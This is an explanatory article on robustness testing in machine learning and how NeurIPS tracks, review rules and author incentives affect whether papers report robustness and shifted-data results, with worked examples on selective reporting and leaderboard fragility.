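# Conference Tracks and Requirements for Robustness Testing in Machine Learning

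## What robustness evaluation is and how conferences shape it

In machine learning, researchers fit a program, called a model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They hold some examples back and score the model on those to measure how well it has learned. This test becomes a benchmark when many research groups use the same held-back examples and scoring. A benchmark score is usually the main result in a paper that proposes a new method. The score is an average over one collection of inputs, under one set of conditions.

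Robustness evaluation means testing whether such a result holds when the inputs, the data source, the random seed, the evaluation settings or an adversary change. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposed questionnaire for documenting AI evaluations, defines a model's robustness as "performance stability under perturbations, distribution shifts, or adversarial manipulation". It separately lists the robustness of the evaluation itself, meaning whether a score holds when the prompt wording, seed or output limit changes. It is often hard to tell which has failed. If reformatting the questions lowers a score, the cause may be a fragile model or a badly built benchmark.

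### The main kinds of test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, a 2023 review of language-processing research, defines this formally. Let $X$ be the inputs, $Y$ the correct answers, $P_0$ the process that produced the training data, and $\tilde{P}$ the process that produces the new data. The inputs have shifted if $P_0(X) \neq \tilde{P}(X)$, and the mix of correct answers has shifted if $P_0(Y) \neq \tilde{P}(Y)$. For example, the review cites reading-comprehension models trained on Wikipedia that performed poorly on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews.

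A low score on new data could also mean that the new data are harder. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes one way to check for this. The researchers divided real user prompts into 192 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sets. On each unfamiliar set, they compared models trained on the familiar prompts with reference models trained on the unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar prompts are merely difficult, the reference models should also score poorly, so the gap between the scores should be small.

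Adversarial evaluation tests a model on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Editing one character in a word like "wonderful" can produce a word that was not in the model's training data, though a human reader barely notices the change. A "white-box" attacker can use the model's internals to compute which edits will do the most damage, while a "black-box" attacker sees only the final answers. The survey treats adversarial inputs as a kind of distribution shift, which is mathematically tidy, but intent matters when planning tests because only an attacker searches for a model's weakest point. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) separates deliberate attempts to mislead a model from unintended changes, such as sensor noise, image compression, bad weather and gradual drift over time.

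Small input changes leave the task as it was and alter only its surface. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, took eight common benchmarks for language models and added typos, stray spaces, irrelevant personas and reworded questions, none of which should change the correct answer. Average scores fell by as much as about 21%. Typos and other word-level edits did consistent damage: on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst edit of this type cost Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 6.49 points and GPT-5 9.32 points. Rewording was mostly harmless, costing Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.38 points, but GPT-5 lost 5.66. (GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to a minimum, so these figures may not describe the model at full effort.)

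Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's right and wrong answers into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variation from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variation from answers to the same question changing between right and wrong when its wording changes. For some models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ made up as much as half of the total. This share is an upper bound on the effect of wording, because each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed by chance.

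Chance is the remaining source of change. A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws, and language models use these draws to choose each word. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training language models without answer keys, reports a finished model's scores under three seeds. The test was the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The scores were 44.6, 46.5 and 44.2, even though each averaged 32 attempts per problem. The paper therefore treats gaps of a point or less on a 30-problem set as noise.

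The same paper varied one evaluation setting, the maximum length of an answer. On problems from another competition, a stricter limit cut the starting model's score from 66.0 to 57.3 and the newly trained model's from 76.5 to 69.2. The order of the methods stayed the same. The result is therefore robust if the claim is that the new method beats the starting model, but not if the claim is that it scores 76.5.

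### Two models, two rankings

Rankings do not always survive. Take two invented models, A and B, which do the same task.

| | Standard test | Shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 60% | 34 points |
| Model B | 92% | 78% | 14 points |

Two accurate papers will rank A and B in opposite orders if one reports only the standard test, where A leads by two points, and the other reports only the shifted data, where B leads by eighteen.

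The better model for a user depends on how often they expect inputs like the shifted ones. If a share $q$ of the inputs is like that, A's expected accuracy is $94 - 34q$ and B's is $92 - 14q$. The two are equal when $q = 0.1$, so B is better when more than one input in ten resembles the shifted data. A reader can't work this out from the first column alone. Reversals like this are common in real comparisons. Romanou and colleagues found that a single surface change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

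Robustness evaluations should consider a model's scores as well as the drop between them. A model C that scores 55% on the standard test and 54% on the shifted data loses only one point, but it is worse than A and B on both. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how traffic will move, therefore scores both quality and stability. Quality compares a model with a naive predictor that has no map and no information about other road users. Stability compares the model with a version of itself trained without the shift. A NeurIPS 2026 competition for vision models also uses two measurements, assessing entries on clean data and again under conditions such as rain, blur, noise and compression (Agnihotri, 2026, *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION AND IMPORTANT DATES*).

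### What "comprehensive" can mean

Calls for comprehensive robustness evaluation can ask for quite different things, with different costs.

One way to broaden robustness evaluation is to add more kinds of test. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 706 image models, all built to resist adversarial inputs, under 23 shifts in the data and 6 types of attack that the models' designers had not planned for. Resistance to attack fell severely on shifted data, but it could be predicted from resistance on familiar data because the two had a roughly linear relationship. Where such a relationship holds, a simpler test on familiar data can replace part of a more demanding test on shifted data. A single study of one family of models is weak evidence that the relationship holds elsewhere.

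"Comprehensive" can also mean stronger tests of the same kind. A model may withstand an attacker who tries random misspellings but fail against one who uses the model's gradients, which measure how each small edit would change its output. Reporting only the weaker attack makes the model look safer than it is.

Robustness evaluation can also require more repetitions. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state to judge how far to trust its answers. Scores varied more from seed to seed as the test data moved further from the training data, so a shifted test needs more repetitions than a standard one to reach the same precision. For one probe, under the largest shift, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 after averaging over three. The paper still bases its main results on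 one seed and justifies this by noting that the overall pattern held across seeds. That defence is reasonable for a broad pattern of decline but weaker for comparing two probes with close scores.

No finite set of tests covers every condition. The possible inputs are endless, new ones keep appearing after publication, and an adversary can study the published tests and try something else. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about auditing mathematical reasoning models, calls it intractable to determine a model's robustness across all possible shifts, so it judges robustness against a defined set of changes to each problem. Testers also cannot assume that success on one test carries over to the rest, because the 2023 survey describes training methods that improved performance on one kind of shifted data and worsened it on another. A conference therefore cannot require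 "robustness" in general, but it can require particular tests or ask authors to say which ones they ran.

### Robustness, reproducibility and generalisation

Reproducibility is whether independent researchers reach the same conclusions by following the documentation the authors shared. Suppose A's code, data, seeds and settings are public, and every laboratory that runs them gets 94%. The result is reproducible but still fragile, because A gets four in ten of the shifted inputs wrong. Conversely, a company might test a model on a dozen private datasets, find it steady on all of them and publish only a summary. The model may well be robust, but nobody outside the company can check.

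Reproducibility and robustness are most closely related in the use of random seeds. If authors publish their seed, others can reproduce the exact result, but they need to repeat the experiment with other seeds to find out whether that result was lucky.

In machine learning, generalisation usually means doing well on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. A generalises very well in that sense. Saying that a method generalises to new settings is a larger claim, for instance that a method developed on English news will also work on medical notes in Swahili. A test on shifted data gives evidence about one new setting, chosen by the testers. B scored 78% in that setting but might score differently in another. Many robustness tests involve no new setting, as when researchers rerun the same benchmark with different seeds.

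The distinction matters when judging conference rules because researchers have studied those on reproducibility and documentation far more than those on robustness. A rule could lead more authors to share code without filling any more of the second column of the table above.

### How a large conference decides

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other fields. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest. Most new methods appear in its main track, the general stream of papers. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%). It had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about thirteen submissions for every area chair.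 The program chairs acknowledge that growth has brought in less experienced people and made decisions noisier.

Under the NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook, authors submit an anonymous paper of at most nine pages, not counting references, an optional appendix and a mandatory checklist of questions about what the paper reports. Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, rate the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair reads the reviews and writes a first summary, the authors respond, and after a discussion the area chair recommends a decision. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs, and the program chairs oversee the whole process. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the area chairs' judgement largely determines the program.

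NeurIPS limits papers to nine pages, so extra experiments tend to go into the appendix, which reviewers are not obliged to read. Authors may describe new results in their response but may not revise the paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. A robustness test therefore counts for most if the authors run it before the deadline. Reviewers can mark a paper down for too little testing, since the scoring guide gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject, but the handbook also warns area chairs against unreasonable requests for additional experiments. How much robustness testing a paper needs thus depends largely on its reviewers.

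### Two remedies

Papers often leave robustness tests out, and a conference that wants more of them has two main tools.

A conference can open a dedicated track, a separate stream with its own call for papers and review criteria for one kind of contribution. The NeurIPS (2026) call for the Evaluations & Datasets Track includes stress-testing and auditing in its definition of evaluation, and does not require submissions to introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. Researchers can therefore publish a study of where existing models fail. However, authors must choose one track when they submit, because the NeurIPS (2026) main-track call bars them from submitting a paper to several tracks or switching later.

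Conferences can also set requirements for every paper. The stricter kind is mandatory supplementary evaluation, which means tests beyond the main experiments, reported in the paper or its appendix. The lighter kind is disclosure alone, usually through a checklist.

With a dedicated track, model A's authors can still publish only the 94% in the main track. Another group may later test A on shifted data and publish the 60%, if A interests them enough, but readers of the first paper may never come across the second. With mandatory supplementary evaluation, the first paper reports both numbers, provided that the venue required the right kind of test. Under a disclosure rule, A's authors can comply by stating truthfully that they ran no test on shifted data, so readers know that a number is missing but not what it is.

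## Why authors leave robustness tests out

Both remedies rest on an argument about incentives. Papers test robustness too little, and authors gain by leaving the tests out because a bad result can get a paper rejected. Conferences control that gain because they choose which papers to accept, so they should change their tracks or rules until leaving a test out no longer benefits authors. Some of these claims are better supported than others. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that authors skip tests mainly because of incentives, not for a more ordinary reason such as cost.

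### Do papers test too little?

Researchers have complained about thin evaluation for decades. In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe wrote that AI researchers rarely published performance evaluations of any kind, and urged them to ask under what circumstances a system would fail. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt objected that authors passed off speculation as explanation, did not work out which part of a method had produced an improvement, used mathematics to impress, and chose misleading words. They named robustness checks, ideally on other datasets as well as other settings, as one mark of the strongest empirical papers. Their criticism was partly aimed at their own earlier work, and they did not count how often the checks were missing.

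In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled papers published at four large conferences between 2016 and 2021 and kept the 103 that compared methods on benchmarks. These papers used 4.1 datasets on average, and more than 65% used three or fewer. Liao and colleagues did not name a correct number of datasets, since it depends on the task.

Most of their work was a review of 107 papers that criticise evaluation in fields from computer vision to recommender systems. They sorted the failures into those of internal and external validity. Internal failures make a comparison unsound on its own benchmark, for example when researchers tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. External failures occur when success on the benchmark doesn't carry over to other problems. In one case, models that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays had partly learned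 to spot the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. Performance on clinically relevant groups of images fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

According to the same review, studies of ImageNet, SQuAD and more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little or no overfitting to the test questions, even though researchers have reused popular test sets for a decade. This is reassuring, but the finding concerns new examples from the same source, so it is weak evidence about shifted data.

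Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, asked how much a lead on a leaderboard establishes. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, usually by average score. Take two models, A and B, and $k$ datasets. Let $\delta_i$ be A's lead over B on dataset $i$, and suppose that A has the better average. Oh applies three diagnostics:

$$d = \frac{\bar{\delta}}{s_\delta} \qquad \mathrm{WR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\delta_i > 0] \qquad \mathrm{BP} = \frac{1}{k}\min\{|S| : \text{A does not lead once } S \text{ is removed}\}$$

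The effect size $d$ is A's average lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead across datasets. The win rate WR is the share of datasets on which A beats B. The breakdown point BP is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would erase A's lead. Oh calls a comparison fragile if $d \leq 0.2$, $\mathrm{WR} \leq 0.6$ or $\mathrm{BP} \leq 0.2$.

Suppose A beats B by 12 points on one dataset out of ten and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so A ranks first. But its effect size is below 0.1, its win rate is 0.1, and its breakdown point is 0.1, because dropping the one dataset where A wins reverses the order.

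Oh compared every pair among the top models (usually 20) on each of ten leaderboards covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. The share of fragile pairs ranged from 39% on HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard. Across all 1,702 pairs, about 52% were fragile, consistent with Oh's finding that more than half of top-model comparisons fail at least one diagnostic.

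The majority is small and depends on how the boards are counted. Oh splits one leaderboard for tabular data into three boards and one for time series into two. Those five and a video board are the only ones above half, so counting each original leaderboard once gives three above and four below. Oh also states that the rates stay above 50% under the most lenient thresholds tested, but this cannot be true of the four boards that are below 50% at the default thresholds.

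More datasets of the same kind would not have changed the results much, because all three diagnostics are ratios, and similar datasets make them more precise but not larger. On HELM MMLU, the failure rate was about the same whether Oh used 7 subjects or all 57. It was highest among the ten best models, where authors are most likely to claim first place.

These figures measure how much an average can hide, but not what authors omit, since a paper may report every score and still emphasize the average. That emphasis matters because readers may well take "state of the art" to mean more than a slightly better average. Oh found the phrase in the abstracts of about 28% of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and 41% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

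Papers also report little about random seeds. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that many recent papers report averages over several seeds without the variance. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false alarms in electronics inspection, found no earlier work on its problem that reported more than one run, though there was little earlier work to look at.

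Even papers about robustness can test too little. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, examined how researchers test whether language models keep to their safety rules when users try to get around them. The usual datasets hold only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If 75 out of 150 attempts succeed, the measured rate is 50% and its standard deviation is

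$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.417 to 0.583. A safeguard that cut the true rate from 50% to 45% could easily look useless, or even harmful, in such a test. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many prompts.

Small implementation choices can also change a test's result. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard test on one model in several ways that a careful researcher might choose, varying details such as the formatting template and numerical precision. The measured success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They add that few papers in the area report any uncertainty.

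The complaint that papers rest on narrow evidence is well supported, but none of these studies counted how many papers leave out a robustness test that their claims required. That number is the most important missing evidence in the case for conferences and journals to act.

### What authors gain by omission

Suppose some authors have finished a paper and are deciding whether to test their method on shifted data. In this invented example, the paper has a 30% chance of acceptance if they skip the test, 20% if they report a weakness and 40% if they report that the method is robust. The test has a 60% chance of revealing a weakness.

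| What the authors do | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Never test | 30% |
| Always test and report the result | 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28% |
| Test, but report only good news | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 40% = 34% |

Full honesty is the worst of the three policies and selective reporting is the best. To see what would change that, write $a_0$ for the chance of acceptance when the authors omit the test, $a_w$ when they report a weakness, $a_s$ when they report strength, and $p$ for the probability of a weakness. The advantage of selective reporting over full reporting is

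$$[p\,a_0 + (1-p)\,a_s] - [p\,a_w + (1-p)\,a_s] = p\,(a_0 - a_w).$$

Here it is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. Full reporting is the better choice only if $a_0 < a_w$, meaning that reviewers penalize omission more than a reported weakness.

The reward for good results, $a_s$, cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect the gap. If reviewers valued robust methods more and accepted 60% of papers that reported strength, more authors would run the test. But always reporting would give an acceptance rate of 36% and selective reporting 42%, still a gap of 6 points.

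A mild penalty for omission has a similar effect. If $a_0$ falls from 30% to 25%, always reporting (28%) beats never testing (25%), but selective reporting (31%) beats both. At 15%, full reporting beats selective reporting, 28% to 25%. A venue could encourage full reporting more gently by leaving $a_0$ at 30% and raising $a_w$ to 35%, so that reporting a weakness helps a paper a little. Full reporting would then yield 37% and selective reporting 34%.

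Real authors also care about their reputations and the truth, and many do report weaknesses. The example matters only if reviewers treat a paper that reports a weakness more harshly than one that reports none. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) notes that models with higher estimated accuracy are more likely to reach publication, which is some evidence that reviewers do this, but not proof.

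The most direct evidence on what authors withhold comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, where the main hope is to save computing time. It compares 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method with a random sample of 60 that used a technique known to be slower than standard methods. The abstract included a comparison of speed or computation in 61 of the 76 papers (80%), but in only 5 of the 60 (8%). Only 7 of the 60 (12%) reported the comparison anywhere.

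The computation required probably explains little of this gap. Papers in both groups compared their accuracy with that of standard solvers, so they could presumably have timed those solvers too. A more innocent explanation is that the 60 papers left out what their readers already knew. But in a separate sample, 220 of the 232 abstracts that mentioned a positive or negative result mentioned only positive ones.

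The favourable comparisons were often unfair as well. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) used a weak baseline, such as a standard method slowed by needlessly high accuracy. They repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, and machine learning did worse in seven.

This study covers one subfield and looks at missing speed comparisons, not missing robustness tests. McGreivy and Hakim found good evidence that authors leave out bad results. But they worked from published papers and had no acceptance rates, so they could not measure how much reporting those results would have reduced a paper's chance of acceptance.

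Authors can gain a lot by choosing which results to show. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets and found that, with a suitable choice of four datasets, six of the methods (46%) could rank first and 77% could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of test data, demonstrates the problem with a deliberately empty idea that looks good on twenty hand-picked datasets. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), on methods for choosing a model's inputs, found that studies reported between 2 and 19 datasets, which leaves authors plenty of room to choose.

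All of these results measure how much opportunity authors have to cherry-pick datasets. Roque and colleagues also count a random choice of datasets as cherry-picking if the datasets are unrepresentative, and they do not estimate how often authors cherry-pick on purpose.

### Why readers do not simply assume the worst

Economists have an argument that this problem should resolve itself. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models buyers who expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. The same reasoning can apply to papers. Suppose that every author has run the test, that reviewers know this, and that results are excellent, good, fair or poor. Authors with excellent results report them. Reviewers then assume that an unreported result is good at best, so authors with good results do better to report theirs. Authors with fair results then have the same reason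 to report, and only those with poor results stay silent. In the example above, reviewers would infer weakness from silence, $a_0$ would fall to 20%, and selective reporting would gain nothing.

The reasoning fails if reviewers do not know who ran the test. Suppose that half of all authors test and report only good news, while the other half never test. Out of 100 papers, 20 report strength and 80 are silent. Of the silent papers, 30 have a weakness that the authors found, 30 have a weakness that nobody looked for, and 20 are robust but untested. A reviewer who knew these proportions would give a silent paper a 25% chance (0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40%). That is below 30% but above the 20% for admitting a weakness, so authors who find one still do better to stay silent and blend in with the untested papers. *The UCR Time Series Archive* similarly argues that when datasets are omitted, an outsider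 has essentially no way to tell a fair selection from a biased one. A checklist question about whether authors ran the test would separate the two groups if authors answered truthfully.

Strong performers sometimes withhold their results too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A well-known laboratory's silence about robustness may be equally hard to interpret.

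Readers also tend to be too trusting. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), a sender could disclose or withhold a piece of information, and a receiver had to guess its value. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Reviewers get very little feedback of that kind, since they rarely learn what an author left out. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that overworked reviewers may not have time to notice a paper's problems. A missing test also takes more thought to notice than a bad one.

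### How much of the gain venues control

Conferences decide which papers to accept, so they can change the numbers in the example. Oh argues that conferences currently do not penalize claims that go beyond the evidence, and that authors who choose to hedge lose ground to those who don't. Oh does not test this claim about competition, but it explains why both Oh and Beyer and colleagues want venues to set the norms.

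However, each conference controls only its own decisions. Suppose that one conference cuts $a_0$ to 15% while another leaves it at 30%, and that both accept 20% of papers that report a weakness. Authors who have found a weakness submit to the strict conference first and, if rejected, to the lenient one. If they omit the test both times, their overall chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%. If they report the weakness both times, it is 36%. They do best by reporting the weakness to the strict conference and deleting it for the lenient one, which gives them a 44% chance. The strict conference therefore receives honest papers, but many of those it rejects are resubmitted elsewhere with the weakness removed from the text.

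Authors also have incentives from outside conferences. Lipton and Steinhardt point to the press and to investors, who have sometimes funded a start-up because of a single paper. McGreivy and Hakim add that careers in scientific machine learning and lucrative jobs in industry depend on a general belief that the technology will be useful.

Companies can bypass conferences altogether. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's preferences between their answers. The site let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) writes the lead that the public sees as

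$$M = \max_{v \leq k} S_{pv} - S_q,$$

where $S_{pv}$ is the score of the provider's variant $v$ and $S_q$ is the rival's score. The public never sees the losing variants or learns their number, $k$. A conference rule cannot reach a company that announces its model on a leaderboard and never submits a paper. It has far more hold over doctoral students and academics, who need the publications.

### Whether venues should use that control

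Even if venues have this power, using it could do harm. Lipton and Steinhardt raise several objections to their own advice. Faster, messier publishing may produce more progress overall. For example, a breakthrough paper on ImageNet classification combined several techniques without testing which ones mattered. Some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it. High standards might also keep out unusual ideas, and in economics they can make publication take years. Finally, researchers other than a method's inventors can examine it carefully. This last objection counts against requiring tests in every paper but supports a dedicated track for them.

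Lipton and Steinhardt reply that meeting their standards often takes only "a few extra days of experiments" and more careful writing, and that authors should ignore the standards if following them would mean keeping an idea to themselves. Whether a few days is realistic depends on the test.

Beyer and colleagues also object that machine learning has advanced quickly despite poor measurement. Image generation, for example, improved enormously while researchers were criticising its standard metrics. This suggests that the field can progress with bad evaluation, but it is not evidence that better evaluation would have slowed it down.

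### Explanations other than incentives

If authors leave robustness tests out for reasons that have little to do with getting their papers accepted, changing the incentives may achieve little, and other remedies may work better.

Some robustness tests take a lot of computing time. Beyer and colleagues report that strong safety tests of language models can need hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, so a set of 150 prompts can require tens of millions. In the example above, testing and reporting only good results beats never testing by just 4 points, so authors who value the computing time more than those 4 points will not test. A strict requirement would therefore be hardest on small laboratories. A venue could instead accept smaller samples or ask only for tests that need little computing. Beyer and colleagues cite a study in which 100 carefully chosen questions gave a reliable estimate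 of models' scores on a benchmark of more than 15,000. They also warn that when every paper picks its own small sample, later researchers have to rerun all the rival methods on it, which takes more computing in total.

The effort of running more experiments cannot fully explain why authors leave out robustness results, because some of these results require no new experiments. Oh's diagnostics need only the score on each dataset, which authors already have. Anyone who reports an average over several seeds could also report the variance.

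Authors may also lack the skill or the tools. McGreivy and Hakim blame weak baselines partly on machine-learning researchers' limited knowledge of numerical methods, and say that even specialists struggle to predict which method will be fastest on a given problem. They also think most authors mean well, but that people looking for uses of machine learning are less interested in reporting where it doesn't help. Toolkits exist for safety tests, but Beyer and colleagues find that many researchers still write their own code because the toolkits are inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Academics get little credit for maintaining such software. If skill is the obstacle, requiring robustness tests will produce many badly run ones, and reviewers with the same knowledge gaps may accept them. Training and better tools would help more, and a dedicated track could give the people who build the tools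 a publication for their work.

In some areas researchers have not agreed on what to test. Beyer and colleagues compared two automatic judges, which are models that decide whether another model's answer broke the rules, on more than five million answers. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular tests and up to 24% between models. Definitions of success also vary between papers. If a conference imposed one test on everybody, the choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and authors would soon tune their methods to it. The conference could instead ask authors to name and justify the test they used, or encourage research that compares the tests until a standard emerges. The lack of a standard also makes selective reporting easier. When reasonable set-ups of the same test give anything from 71% to 85%, authors can pick the figure that suits them without leaving out the results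 of any test they mention.

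## Tracks for research on evaluation

Suppose a research group tests someone else's model on shifted data and finds that its accuracy falls from 94% to 60%. The model's users would want to know this, but most main-track papers present a new method, and the group has none. A dedicated track is meant to make such a study worth doing. The group competes mainly with other evaluation papers, under guidelines written for that kind of work, and gets a full conference publication if its paper is accepted. The testing also doesn't depend on persuading the model's developers to run an experiment that might hurt their own paper.

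The formal change to the review criteria can be small. In the 2026 guidelines for its evaluation track, NeurIPS tells reviewers to use the same four criteria as in the main track. It adds that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that exposing failures or evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. NeurIPS presents this as its general definition of originality, so a main-track reviewer could already accept a paper without a new method. The main differences in the evaluation track are that papers compete with a different set of submissions and reviewers get instructions for each type of paper. For example, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a benchmark paper need not beat a baseline, an existing method used for comparison.

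### From datasets to evaluations

NeurIPS opened its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. According to NeurIPS's account of the track's 2025 results, the aim was to publish work on datasets, benchmarks and evaluation methods that often did not fit the usual form of an algorithms paper.

The organisers then added rules almost every year, as Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) recount in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*. From the start, authors had to provide a public link and a data licence. NeurIPS also encouraged them to fill in a datasheet, a standard set of questions about how and why they made the dataset. It required machine-readable metadata in 2022, disclosure of any use of language models in 2023, and a particular metadata format and a formal checklist in 2025. None of these documentation rules required authors to run a robustness test.

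The track grew quickly and then levelled off. The submission counts below come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

| Year | Submissions | Change | Acceptance rate | Main-track rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 987 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 1,820 | +84% | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | +10% | 24.9% | 24.5% |

The track's 2025 acceptance rate is based on the 497 accepted papers counted in *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026). The track had 281 area chairs and about seven submissions for each, compared with thirteen in the main track.

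The chairs wanted the track's acceptance rate to be similar to the main track's. From 2024 they brought its standards closer to the main track's, and in 2025 they worked with the main-track organisers to recruit reviewers and adopted most of the same procedures. This benefits authors because a publication from an easier track would probably count for less in a job application. But the track rejects about three in four submissions, so a group submitting an audit has roughly the same chance of acceptance as a group submitting a new method.

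Reviewers also find evaluation papers hard to rank. The chairs observed that scores in the track tended to be higher and closer together than in the main track. They suggested that this was because a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and because its merit is partly a matter of taste, since a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one for a popular task. NeurIPS therefore had senior area chairs rank the papers they oversaw and write a detailed case for any below the track's average score of 4.25. A robustness benchmark's chances of acceptance thus depend heavily on whether a few senior people find its subject important.

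Some reviewers apparently still asked for new methods. In a survey NeurIPS sent after its 2025 decisions, 58% of the 851 authors who replied agreed that the new hosting and metadata rules had led to fairer or more thorough reviews. Another 25% thought review quality needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers put too much emphasis on methodological novelty. NeurIPS does not report how many made that complaint, and authors whose papers were rejected have an obvious reason to make it. Still, the complaint suggests that a separate track does not by itself remove the demand for novelty.

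In 2026 the organisers renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) explained that as models become more standardised and widely available, evaluation methods increasingly determine researchers' conclusions. Datasets stayed in scope, but authors now have to explain what claims their data can support, under what assumptions and with what limitations. A large dataset released without this explanation would probably fall outside the track.

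### The 2026 rules

The new scope covers most of the work that often gets overlooked in the main track. NeurIPS invites studies of how benchmarks fail, comparisons of evaluation designs, audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations, negative results, and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. It also invites work on benchmark saturation, where models score so highly that a test can no longer distinguish between them.

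The reviewing guidelines include a category for reproducing, auditing and stress-testing evaluations, which concerns the robustness of the evaluation more than that of the model. A paper showing that changes in wording reorder a leaderboard would fit there, while one showing that a particular model fails on shifted data could be submitted as a negative result. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) lists failures of deployed AI systems among the negative results it welcomes, provided that thorough experiments demonstrate them. Negative results that rest mainly on a mathematical proof can go to the main track, which has a topic for them.

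Reviewers of negative results should look for "rigorous, systematic analysis" and ask whether the finding is deep and carefully controlled. The group in the opening example would need to do more than report a drop of 34 points. It would also need to show that the new data were not just harder, perhaps by training reference models on those data.

NeurIPS now uses double-blind review by default, which hides authors' names from reviewers, because the track now covers much more than datasets. In earlier years, authors could choose single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper, because a dataset's web page often reveals its makers. Authors can still request it if their paper centres on a dataset that they cannot anonymise for scientific or ethical reasons, such as medical records on a hospital's own server. Anonymity may matter more for an audit than for a dataset. Reviewers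 might find it harder to judge only the evidence if they knew that a little-known group was criticising a famous laboratory's benchmark, or that a company was criticising a rival's.

NeurIPS requires authors to release code at submission if their main contribution is something that other people will run, such as a benchmark suite, a data generator or a software tool. For an analysis or an audit, it encourages authors to release code but lets them omit it if the paper contains enough detail for reviewers to assess the claims. Authors who withhold code must explain why, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge the explanation. The call for papers requires code for benchmark suites, but the guidelines for reviewing benchmark papers describe it as "strongly encouraged".

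This flexibility makes sense for a conceptual paper that has no software, but it is harder to defend for stress tests. Beyer and colleagues found that a result can depend on details as small as formatting and numerical precision, which are easy to leave out of a written description. An audit published without code could therefore have the same fault as the work it criticises.

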